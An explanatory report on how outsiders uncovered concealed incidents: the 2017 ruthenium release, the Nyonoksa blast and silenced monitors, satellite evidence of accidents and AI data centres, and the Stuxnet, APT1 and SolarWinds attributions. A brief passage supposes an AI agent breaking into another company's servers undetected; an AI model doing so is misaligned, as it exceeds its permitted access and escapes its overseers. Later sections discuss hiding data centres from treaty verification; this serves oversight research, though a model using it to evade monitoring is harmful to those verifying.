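Rosatom first called the ruthenium natural background radiation, according to The Moscow Times (2017). But ruthenium-106 has no natural background, because only fission produces it. On 20 November the Russian weather service, Roshydromet, confirmed "extremely high contamination" in the southern Urals. DW's *Radioactivity source narrowed down* (2017) reported that levels had risen to 986 times those of the previous month at Argayash, near Mayak, and 440 times at Novogorny. These multiples make the amounts sound more alarming than they were, because the air normally contains almost no ruthenium-106. Mayak replied that the dose was 20,000 times below the permitted annual level. Two days later Rosatom said there had been no incident at any of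 its sites, and TASS reported that the nuclear regulator had found no breaches at Mayak.

On 8 December a commission led by Rosatom suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite that burned up in the atmosphere (RFE/RL, *Russia Says Falling Satellite Could Have Been Source Of Radioactive Cloud*). The scientists said only that they "cannot rule out" such a source (Space Daily, *Russia says satellite could have caused radioactive pollution*). French scientists had already considered and abandoned the idea.

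The satellite explanation had several problems. Ruthenium-106 decays too quickly to be a sensible power source for a satellite, and space agencies, including Russia's, knew of no satellite carrying it that had come down. A burning satellite would also have left more ruthenium in the upper air than near the ground. But on 2 October, the station on Sonnblick, a 3,105-metre Austrian mountain, measured less than a twentieth of the concentration found at lower altitude in Klagenfurt. The trace of ruthenium-103 was even harder to explain, because only about one part in 600 would have remained after a year in orbit.

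Russian officials had a stronger argument about the ground near Mayak. A scientist at IBRAE, the nuclear safety institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said that such a release should have left concentrations there hundreds of thousands of times above normal. Rosatom added in 2019 that such a release would have set off alarms, and that an independent laboratory had checked 250 employees and found no excess exposure. In December 2017 a French group, CRIIRAD, took soil samples at eight places around the plant, no closer than about 16 kilometres. Only one contained an abnormal amount of ruthenium. Masson and colleagues accept that this is less than one might expect from a major release, but answer that eight samples could easily have missed the path of the cloud, and that scientists do not understand well how gaseous ruthenium settles.

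Samples from inside the site might have resolved the question. European regulators asked for measurements there, but their joint body, ENSREG, says the request "did not receive a positive answer". IBRAE had set up an international commission of inquiry, which met in January and April 2018. According to IBRAE, the commission noted at its first meeting that Russian inspectors had found no deviations from normal operation at Mayak. After the second, the Swedish regulator said there was too little data to confirm any source (Dalton, 2018, *Commission Has Failed To Pinpoint Source Of Ru-106 Leak, Says Sweden's SSM*). In July 2019 Rosatom told World Nuclear News that the inquiry had found that an accidental release was "inconsistent with the established facts", which made an inconclusive result sound as if it had ruled out an accident.

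In December 2017 a senior official at Mayak took what Bellona (2017), an environmental group, called "a small step" towards accepting that the ruthenium could have come from there. As of late 2026, no Russian authority is known to have gone further. In June 2020 stations in Estonia, Finland and Sweden detected a different mixture that included ruthenium-106 and caesium-137. The IAEA again asked its members about the source, and no national authority acknowledged that release either, according to Hoffman (2024).

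### The explosion at Nyonoksa

Russia acknowledged the Nyonoksa explosion on the day it happened, 8 August 2019. The defence ministry described an accident with a liquid-fuelled rocket engine and said radiation was normal. But officials in Severodvinsk, a city 47 kilometres away, announced online that radiation there had risen for about 40 minutes. Residents rushed to buy iodine, and the city took the notice down.

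Two days later Rosatom said five of its employees had died in a test involving an "isotope power source" for a rocket engine. On 12 August their coffins stood in the main square of Sarov, the nuclear research city where they had worked. Roshydromet then reported that radiation in Severodvinsk had peaked at 4 to 16 times the normal level and taken two and a half hours to subside.

An isotope power source makes electricity from the heat of a decaying material, usually one that lasts for years, and needs no chain reaction. But the isotopes that Roshydromet later listed from Severodvinsk included strontium-91, which has a half-life of about ten hours, and barium-139, which has a half-life of less than 90 minutes. Only very recent fission could have produced them. Nils Bøhmer, a Norwegian nuclear safety expert, concluded that the accident had involved a reactor.

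On 10 October an American diplomat, Thomas DiNanno, told a United Nations committee that, according to his government, a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile that had been on the seabed since a failed test early in 2018. Russia calls the missile Burevestnik, and NATO calls it Skyfall. A salvage ship and a ship for handling nuclear waste were at the range on the day of the explosion, which fits this account. The isotopes also fit, but they would look much the same if the specialists had been testing a reactor on a platform. Some Western analysts doubted that the missile was involved at all.

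Vladimir Putin said in November that the dead men had been testing an "unparalleled" weapon, and his spokesman said the investigation's findings would remain secret. Nobody had warned staff at a hospital in Arkhangelsk that three of the injured men might be radioactive. One doctor later tested positive for caesium-137, and the authorities made the medical staff sign non-disclosure agreements.

### The stations that stopped reporting

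The Vienna-based Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) coordinates a worldwide network to detect secret nuclear tests. Its instruments register shocks in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air. About 80 stations also filter the air for radioactive particles, which help to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. The raw data are confidential, and outside scientists must sign an agreement to use them. Four stations detected an event that coincided with the Nyonoksa explosion, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* (2019).

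The CTBTO relies on host countries to operate its monitoring stations, according to The Fiji Times. Dubna and Kirov, the two Russian radiation stations nearest to the explosion, stopped sending data on 10 August. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation in which a plume from Nyonoksa would have reached them on 10 and 11 August. *Radiation Monitoring Stations Offline After Mysterious Russian Blast* (VOA News, 2019) reports that two more stations stopped sending data on 13 August, and *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) puts the total at five. Russian officials told the CTBTO that they were having "communication and network issues". The public learned of the gap after Zerbo described it to a newspaper reporter (Gordon, 2019, *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast*). Two stations were working again by 20 August.

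Nobody has proved that Russia switched the stations off. Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) considers whether the outages could have been a coincidence. Russia had six such stations, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019). If each was out of order one day in 20, independently of the others, at least four would be out together on about one day in 12,000. This calculation fails if the stations shared a communications link, and Russia reported a network fault. But a shared fault would more likely have stopped them all at once, whereas the two nearest the explosion stopped first and others stopped three days later.

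If Russia did interfere, it was too late to hide the explosion, but it may have hidden something about the device. Filters close to the site could have collected a fuller mixture of isotopes, from which foreign experts might have learned about the reactor and its fuel. A station farther away, in northern Norway, collected only a tiny amount of radioactive iodine between 9 and 12 August. Norwegian stations detect radioactive iodine six to eight times a year, usually from an unknown source, and the authorities could not connect this sample to Nyonoksa. A state therefore gains most from disabling detectors when a release is small. After a nuclear test, stations in many other countries would probably still detect the explosion.

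The missing data kept the accident in the news for more than another week. Outsiders could recognise the gap because they knew which stations should have been reporting. It gave them a reason to suspect concealment, but did not show what Russia might be concealing. A government that relies on an AI developer's own telemetry would face the same difficulty, and would notice an interruption only if it knew what records to expect.

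### The pressure to admit, compared with Chernobyl

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ruthenium, 2017 | Nyonoksa, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects abroad | Widespread fallout | Harmless traces | None established |
| Effects known at home | Tens of thousands evacuated | None | Five deaths, a brief rise in radiation |
| First acknowledgment | After almost 68 hours, partial | None | Same day, partial |
| Not disclosed | Most details, at first | The source and the cause | The device and the investigation's findings |

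Scientists had far more data on the ruthenium than the Swedes had on the Chernobyl fallout when Moscow made its first statement, and unlike the Swedes, they could name a likely plant. The quality of the evidence therefore does little to explain why Russia responded differently in 2017. In 1986 a reactor was still burning, people had to leave their homes, and neighbouring governments needed information to protect their own populations. In 2017 the release was over before anyone abroad noticed it, and no foreign government had to close a school or withdraw any food. Russia could even argue that such low levels did not trigger its duty to report under the Early Notification Convention.

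Delay also made denial easier. The Soviet government faced questions about Chernobyl while the cloud was over Sweden, but Roshydromet published its high ruthenium readings almost two months after the release. By then inspectors might have found little at Mayak, and Russia controlled who could visit.

At Nyonoksa, the pressure to disclose the accident came mainly from inside Russia. Five families had lost relatives, hospital staff had treated the injured, and a city had measured the radiation. The government could hardly deny the accident, and Rosatom disclosed the deaths and the nuclear material two months before DiNanno spoke. But a full account would have revealed details of a weapon that Russia was still developing. Foreign governments could not point to dangerous fallout to justify demanding a full account, and the American statement did not persuade Russia to publish its investigation.

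## Accidents seen from orbit, and what satellites show of AI data centres

A government can stop a radiation monitor on its own territory from sending data, but not a foreign satellite from passing overhead. Commercial satellites photographed the aftermath of a rocket explosion in Iran in 2019, an apparent submarine sinking in China in 2024 and a botched warship launch in North Korea in 2025. Iran took four days to acknowledge its accident publicly, China did not acknowledge one, and North Korea announced its own within a day. Researchers now use the same kinds of images to estimate the size of AI data centres.

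### Who takes the pictures and who can withhold them

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Union's free Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 metres wide, enough to show cleared land or a new roof. Pixels of 30 centimetres or less show details as small as the fans on a cooling unit, according to *Methodology* by the research group Epoch AI. Planet Labs photographs all the world's land every day, but its daily images are much coarser than 30 centimetres per pixel (Litwintschik, 2026, *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*). Analysts therefore often notice a change in a coarse image and then buy or order a sharp one.

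Radar satellites send out their own signal and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that five radar satellites run by the Emirati company Space42 have a resolution of 25 centimetres. Infrared sensors measure heat, which can show whether a building is in use.

Planet's customers, who include news agencies and researchers, normally receive new images almost immediately, Energy Daily reported. In March 2026, the month after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Planet delayed images of the Gulf states by 96 hours and then images of the Middle East by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely, because the American government had asked all providers to do so (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold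 Iran war images*). Its competitor Vantor said that the government had not contacted it, but it was already restricting access under its own rules. In July the European Union agreed to an American request to hold back Sentinel images of the Gulf for 24 hours (Al Arabiya, 2026, *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release*).

Such requests are hard to refuse because the American government is these companies' largest customer, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) explains. But Chinese companies soon offered pictures of the same places. Kelevitch describes how Washington Post reporters used 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media to count at least 228 damaged buildings and items of equipment at American bases in the Gulf. The reporters checked 109 of the images against Sentinel-2. They could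 confirm that the damage was real, but Iran had chosen which pictures they saw. By late November Planet had restored some access to images of the region.

### The rocket at Semnan

On 29 August 2019, a Planet satellite photographed black smoke rising from a launch pad at the Imam Khomeini Space Center in Iran's Semnan province. The pad held what looked like the charred remains of a rocket. Its paint was fresh, and foreign analysts had been expecting a launch. The American broadcaster NPR published the news that day, according to *Iran's Failed Rocket Launch Spotted from Space (Photo)* (2019).

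PBS's *Satellite photos show apparent explosion on Iran space center launch pad* (2019) reports that Iranian officials and state media did not immediately acknowledge the explosion. Early on Friday the telecommunications minister wrote on Twitter that the satellite awaiting launch was safe, but he did not discuss the rocket. An Iranian official then confirmed the explosion anonymously, according to Dahlgren's *Iranian Satellite Launch Fails* (2019). On 2 September a government spokesman acknowledged it publicly and blamed a technical fault.

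Meanwhile, Donald Trump had tweeted a far sharper picture, apparently a photograph of an intelligence briefing, and denied that the United States was involved. Binnie (2019) reports that the picture showed scorch marks and a damaged launcher, and that analysts identified the satellite that had taken it. Intelligence agencies usually keep such pictures secret to prevent this kind of identification. The leak added detail about an accident that a commercial image had already exposed. Neither picture could show whether the cause was a technical fault or sabotage, because a burnt launch pad may look much the same in either case.

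### The submarine at Wuhan

On 29 May 2024 a submarine was moored at the Wuchang shipyard near Wuhan. Thomas Shugart, a former American submarine officer, bought an image from 13 June that showed what looked like crane barges "clustered around…something" near the same spot. The floating pier had also shifted. He posted his observations on X, according to The EurAsian Times.

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that China's first Zhou-class nuclear-powered attack submarine had sunk beside its pier. An anonymous American defence official confirmed the sinking and dated it to May or June, when images showed the cranes needed to lift the submarine (CBS News). The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was "not familiar with the situation" (KOB, *New Chinese nuclear attack submarine sank during construction, US defense official says*), and Newsday reported that Beijing had not acknowledged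 a sinking.

The public images are weaker evidence than those from Semnan. They show cranes of the kind needed to raise a submarine, but cranes are used around ships for other reasons too. The official may also have had secret intelligence. This helps explain why more than three months passed between the picture and the accusation. Shugart had seen a sign of an accident, but it was widely reported only after the official confirmed it. American officials did not know whether there was nuclear fuel on board, which is what people living along the river would most need to know.

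The official told reporters that a sinking would raise questions about the navy's training, equipment and internal accountability, so China had reason to hide one. China also risked little by staying silent, since no foreign government had to protect anyone from the accident.

### Did satellites make North Korea confess?

Analysts at 38 North had been watching the construction of a destroyer in the North Korean port of Chongjin since February 2025 (*North Korea's Failed Ship Launch*, 2025). The shipyard had no floating dock, so on 21 May workers tried to slide the 5,000-ton ship into the water sideways while the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, looked on. The stern moved too early and the bow stuck on the slipway.

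State media announced the accident on 22 May and reported that Kim had called it a "serious criminal act". CSIS, an American think tank, analysed satellite images from the same day. They show the stern out in the harbour, the bow still ashore and blue tarpaulins over the hull.

Bruce Klingner of the Heritage Foundation, another American think tank, told Radio Free Asia that the government had probably realised it could not hide the ship from commercial satellites (*Too big to conceal*, 2025). The War Zone's *Aftermath Of Disastrous North Korean Frigate Launch Seen In Satellite Image (Updated)* (2025) suggests that the government wanted to announce the failed launch before satellite pictures of it appeared. The earliest of these published pictures are from the day of the announcement, so if satellites influenced the decision to announce it, that was because officials expected exposure. South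 Korean and American intelligence had also been monitoring the launch preparations, and Pyongyang must have assumed this.

But the ship also fell over in front of Kim Jong Un and, analysts told Reuters, probably a large crowd (gCaptain). State media had celebrated the launch of a sister ship only a month earlier, so North Koreans might have wondered what had happened to this one. Kim Dong-yub, a professor in Seoul, thinks the government now admits failures to show resolve, and that the harsh reprimand turned the repair into a test of loyalty. By 26 May the authorities had arrested four officials (Sexton, 2025, *North Korea arrests 4th official over failed warship launch*). North Korea has also acknowledged economic shortcomings without satellite images forcing it to.

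Most likely the satellites made denial pointless, while the witnesses and Kim's wish to punish someone made a loud announcement attractive. Visibility alone doesn't explain the announcement, because the shipyard near Wuhan was just as exposed and China said nothing. It doesn't explain the tone either, since state media could have pre-empted a photograph with a sentence or two but instead reported Kim's fury and then a series of arrests. South Korea doubted the official account of the damage, much of which was underwater or inside the hull, where satellites could not see it.

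### Measuring a data centre by its fans

A large AI data centre is easier to find than a submarine on a riverbed, because its chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside. Epoch AI looks for this cooling equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features but rarely all of them. Its researchers find candidate sites through news, company announcements and social media, then search the surrounding area in satellite images. They can get further details from permits. In the United States, for example, a company normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may include their number and power.

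Epoch has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The overhead allows for other sources of heat, such as lighting and power supplies.

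One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The building's permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons a minute, so the permit implies about 212 MW, within 1% of the estimate from the image.

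Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated the whole site's IT power at 237 MW in September 2026. Epoch calculates that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which gives a range of roughly 170 to 330 MW for Omaha. To estimate computing capacity from power, Epoch also has to infer which chips are inside, usually from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. At Omaha it assumes four kinds of Google's own chips and arrives at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The capacity estimate is therefore subject to errors about both the power and the chips.

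The Omaha result probably overstates the method's accuracy. Epoch adjusted its cooling model partly to fit the sites whose capacity it already knew, so close agreement at those sites is a weak test. The method also depends on recognising the cooling equipment. When researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. Independent sources help with such problems. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

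Epoch estimated that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, partly because permits in other countries are often not online. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar model that also uses satellite images, but sells it privately to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

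### What an AI incident would look like from above

A serious fire at a data centre would be about as visible as the one at Semnan. A sudden shutdown might show in infrared images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips run constantly. If the cooling equipment of a large site went cold overnight, an analyst with earlier images would notice. New security measures, such as a fence or a guardhouse on the access road, would appear more slowly.

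All of these have ordinary explanations. A site may go cold because of a power cut or because its owner is replacing the chips, and a company may build a fence because it has won a military contract. Satellite images showed Epoch that work on the second phase of the Wisconsin site had paused in January 2025, but not why. Inferring a cause from images was also a problem in the study of Wuhan's hospital car parks. Satellite images would be more useful for checking an existing claim. If an employee said that a company had cut the power to a particular building on a particular night, infrared images might support or contradict this.

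Outsiders would also need to know whose models were running there. AI companies rent much of their computing capacity, and 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that the arrangements for a given site are sometimes secret. If part of a shared site shut down, a satellite image would not show which company was renting it.

An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers leaves no such trace. Its chips do the same kind of arithmetic, draw about the same power and give off about the same heat as when the agent is doing what its developer asked. The intrusion travels through a cable as ordinary network traffic. Theft of a model is no easier to see, because the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To detect either event, investigators need network and cloud records, like those in the case of Tencent's agents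 in October 2026.

### Looking for data centres that nobody has declared

Several proposed treaties would limit the training of advanced AI, but inspectors could enforce them only if they knew where the chips were. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of such a treaty to fail as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips. Inspectors can watch a declared site of any size, and only a handful of factories make advanced chips, but a small data centre looks like any other building.

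Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch had counted worldwide, it had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller firms or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A million chips as powerful as the H100 would fill 100 sites of 10 MW each.

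A government could also hide a larger site underground or inside what appears to be a factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests searching for the excavation with geophysical sensors, which states already use to detect underground construction. It warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats images as a way to choose sites to inspect, alongside news reports and the records of companies that sell specialised data-centre equipment.

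Another way to conceal a site would be to withhold pictures of it. Epoch buys many of its images through a marketplace, from vendors such as Vantor and the European company Airbus. If the US government asked for a blackout on images of an American data centre after an accident, as it did for the Middle East, outsiders could still use images from Sentinel-2 or Chinese satellites. They would probably have a harder time if the site were in China and Chinese companies withheld their images.

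Data centres could also be hidden on the seabed. A Chinese company already operates small commercial data centres in sealed capsules about 35 metres down off the island of Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could secretly train a leading model underwater with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The data centre would need 150 to 200 MW, which an undersea cable can easily supply, and seawater would cool it. Heat sensors would be unlikely to find it except in calm, shallow water.

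Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, and technicians could not reach into a sealed capsule to replug a cable. A determined state could install many spare parts and accept long delays, but it would still have to build the capsules in shipyards visible to satellites and lay the power cable with one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships in the world, most of which broadcast their position. To retrieve a broken capsule, it would also have to bring in a crane barge, the same kind of vessel that Shugart noticed near Wuhan. Teague and colleagues consider an underground or disguised site on land more likely.

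## Stuxnet, APT1 and SolarWinds: private firms expose state cyber operations

Most of the evidence of a computer intrusion is in logs and files that belong to companies, and private security firms have repeatedly used it to uncover secret government operations. In 2010 a small firm in Belarus found Stuxnet, a program designed to sabotage industrial equipment in Iran. In 2013 an American company, Mandiant, traced years of corporate espionage to a unit of the Chinese army. In 2020 FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, uncovered a campaign inside American government networks that Washington later attributed to Russian intelligence. Although these operations were deliberate rather than accidental, they show how outsiders can detect something that happens entirely inside computers. No government blamed for them is known to have admitted responsibility.

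### Stuxnet: the target without the attacker

On 17 June 2010 Sergey Ulasen, who ran the antivirus division of VirusBlokAda in Minsk, read a report that a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting despite its operators' efforts to stop it (Zetter, 2011). The cause was a program that spread through an unknown flaw in Windows. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* dates the earliest known sample to June 2009, so the program had gone unnoticed for at least a year.

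Over the summer, analysts at Symantec, an American antivirus company, worked out what Stuxnet did. It looked for computers running Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, the small computers that operate machinery in places such as power plants. It then changed the controllers' instructions and hid the changes from the operators. Symantec also monitored traffic between infected computers and the attackers' servers, and by late September it had counted about 100,000 of them, roughly 60% in Iran.

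Each copy of Stuxnet contained a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to ten original ones, at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. The records indicated the intended victims but did not identify the attacker. Symantec guessed that the work might have taken five to ten core developers six months, which suggested that the attacker was well funded.

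Iran admitted in November 2010 that its nuclear plants had suffered a cyber attack, according to a Reuters headline listed in CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*. The attribution came from the New York Times, which reported on 1 June 2012 that Stuxnet was part of an American and Israeli operation called Olympic Games, begun under George W. Bush and expanded under Barack Obama (Wikipedia). More than sixteen years after Ulasen's discovery, neither government is known to have acknowledged the operation.

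### APT1: from Shanghai to Unit 61398

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) accused Unit 61398 of the Chinese army of stealing data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time. This group stayed in each network for an average of 356 days.

The attackers usually worked through machines they had taken over in other countries, to hide their location. Mandiant observed the attackers logging in to these machines 1,905 times over two years. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, 98% of them Chinese, and in 97% of the sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant traced the activity to four large networks in Shanghai, two of which served Pudong, the district where Unit 61398 was based.

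Some operators also revealed details about themselves. In 2004 one who called himself UglyGorilla joined a Chinese military web forum and asked whether China had "cyber troops". He used the email address he had used on the forum to register an internet domain that the group still controlled in 2013. Elsewhere he gave his name as Wang Dong. Another operator, known as DOTA, had Google text a verification code to a Shanghai mobile phone, then entered it within seconds on a hacked machine that Mandiant was monitoring.

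The evidence that the hackers worked from Shanghai was stronger than the evidence that they belonged to the army unit. Mandiant connected them to Unit 61398 mainly because both were in the same district and had similar skills, targets and resources. It conceded one other, "unlikely" possibility, that a secret organisation was doing the same kind of work just outside the unit's gates. The Internet Governance Project accepted that the intrusions came from Pudong, probably with at least the government's tacit approval, but was not yet convinced that the unit was responsible. Carr (2013), in *More on Mandiant's APT1 Report*, objected to Mandiant's reliance on proximity and thought such a serious conclusion needed a more rigorous test of the alternatives.

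China replied that the report lacked technical proof, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *State role in cyberespionage campaign?*. But the head of the US Senate's intelligence committee called its findings "essentially correct", and her counterpart in the House said they matched what his committee had been seeing, so American officials already knew much of this. Mandiant expected the hackers to change their methods after reading the report, which would make them harder to follow, and a government takes the same risk when it publishes what it knows.

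In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, including one named Wang Dong, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* (2014). Tandon's *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014) reported that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. The indictment supported Mandiant's attribution, although the evidence has not been tested at trial.

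In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly support such theft. China could make this promise without admitting that it had ever done so.

### Did the intrusions fall?

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Their successful break-ins fell from 60 or 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten a month from autumn 2015, according to Lawfare. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

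The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The indictments fit the timing better. FireEye also thought that the 2013 exposure of Chinese hacking had given the US government the political support to confront China. But Xi was reorganising the army at the same time, bringing its hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* lists both American pressure and these reforms as likely causes. Because the two overlapped, it is impossible to separate their effects using the monthly totals.

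Some of the decline may also reflect what FireEye could see. Its figures came from its own investigations and products, and hackers whose tools had been exposed had good reason to switch to ones that were harder to detect. CNAS's *Careful What You Wish for* (2018) describes the Chinese threat as "transformed, not diminished". Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the indictments had moved much of the hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Yet the head of American counterintelligence saw "no indication" of a change, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*.

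The best evidence of a real decline comes from Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. He said he thought China was violating the agreement, but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically (South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). The NSA has its own sources, so FireEye's choice of customers probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

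Violations are hard to prove because the agreement bans theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary spying. If hackers copy the design of an aircraft engine, outsiders may not know whether it will go to a manufacturer or an air force.

### SolarWinds: an unfamiliar phone

In late November 2020, FireEye's security staff received an alert that someone had registered a second phone for login codes on an employee's account. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but the staff checked and found that the employee had not registered it. FireEye described this in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats.

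Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, described the investigation at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). Almost 100 investigators followed every lead and still could not tell how the intruder had got in. The earliest trace was on a server running Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. The investigators took apart an Orion update containing 18,000 files and found a backdoor. The attackers had inserted it while SolarWinds was assembling the software, so customers installed it with a routine update.

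Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the backdoor between March and June 2020. The attackers explored only a small share of these customers' networks. The government knew of about 100 victims by February 2021, including nine federal agencies.

Mandia told the NSA about the breach just before Thanksgiving, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). FireEye published its discovery on 13 December, though no law required it to. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, said that the government's multibillion-dollar cyber defences had missed the campaign, and asked whether anyone would have known about it if FireEye had kept quiet.

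The government had received a signal six months earlier. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a Wired report that the Justice Department noticed unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. The department called in Mandiant and Microsoft, but nobody realised how important the traffic was. Mandiant, which later exposed the campaign, had therefore already examined one of the victims. Mandia told the senators that a software update was the last place an investigator would look. His staff looked there in November because they had run out of other explanations for a break-in at their own company.

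The American government formally attributed the campaign 123 days after FireEye's announcement. Mandia suspected Russian intelligence from the start, and on 5 January 2021 the government called the campaign "likely of Russian origin". At the Senate hearing in February, Microsoft's president said that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and none to anyone else. The head of CrowdStrike, the security firm SolarWinds had hired, said his company could not corroborate a Russian origin but had no reason to doubt it. On 15 April, the government formally named the SVR, with "high confidence", in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021).

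FireEye's analysts took even longer. They did not attribute the intrusions to APT29, the hacking group that the White House had identified with the SVR, until May 2022, according to an update to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). The SVR's director compared the accusations to "a bad detective novel" (RFE/RL's *SVR Chief Denies Russia Was Behind Solarwinds Cyberattack*).

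### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators connect two break-ins by looking for traces that unrelated attackers would be unlikely to share, such as code. Mandiant gives little weight to a hacking tool that anyone can download and much more to a backdoor it has seen nowhere else, though even that is not enough on its own. Groups also share tools, as Mandiant found with some of APT1's. Symantec found that an early version of Stuxnet shared a software platform with Flame, a spying program, which suggested that Stuxnet's developers had access to Flame's source code (Cyber Defense Magazine). This connected the two programs but did not identify the country behind them.

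Attackers also need servers from which to send commands. If the same server address appears in the logs of two victims, the same group probably attacked both. Careful attackers therefore avoid reusing addresses. According to CrowdStrike, the SolarWinds attackers used different addresses for each victim, which made it hard to establish how far the campaign had spread.

APT1's operators logged in mostly from Monday to Friday, between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Chinese time, with a gap of about two hours for lunch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*. These hours suggest office employees rather than hobbyists. But Singapore and Western Australia keep the same time as China, and attackers who know that login times can be analyzed this way can work other hours.

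Attackers' mistakes often provide the most specific evidence. Someone registering a domain for APT1 gave a phone number with China's country code and an address in "Yellow Spring", Ohio, misspelling the town's name. Because China blocks Facebook and Twitter, some operators logged in to those sites from the hacked machines they used for attacks, which helped Mandiant identify them.

Attackers can fake any of these clues, as the Olympic Destroyer attackers did in 2018. It is harder to fake a trail that began years before the investigation, such as the question UglyGorilla asked on the military forum nine years before Mandiant published it.

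### What security firms leave out

Security companies choose which of their discoveries to publish, and their reports also serve as advertising. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) argue that the companies therefore neglect attacks on journalists, activists and charities, who can't afford their services. They collected 629 public reports by security companies and 71 by independent research centres from 2009 to 2018. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and it was the main subject of only 22.

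The companies neglected attacks on civil society even by hackers they followed closely. Fifty-seven company reports covered APT28, a group connected to Russian military intelligence, but only 15 of them mentioned civil society. Yet the security firm SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one of APT28's email campaigns were activists, journalists and non-governmental organisations.

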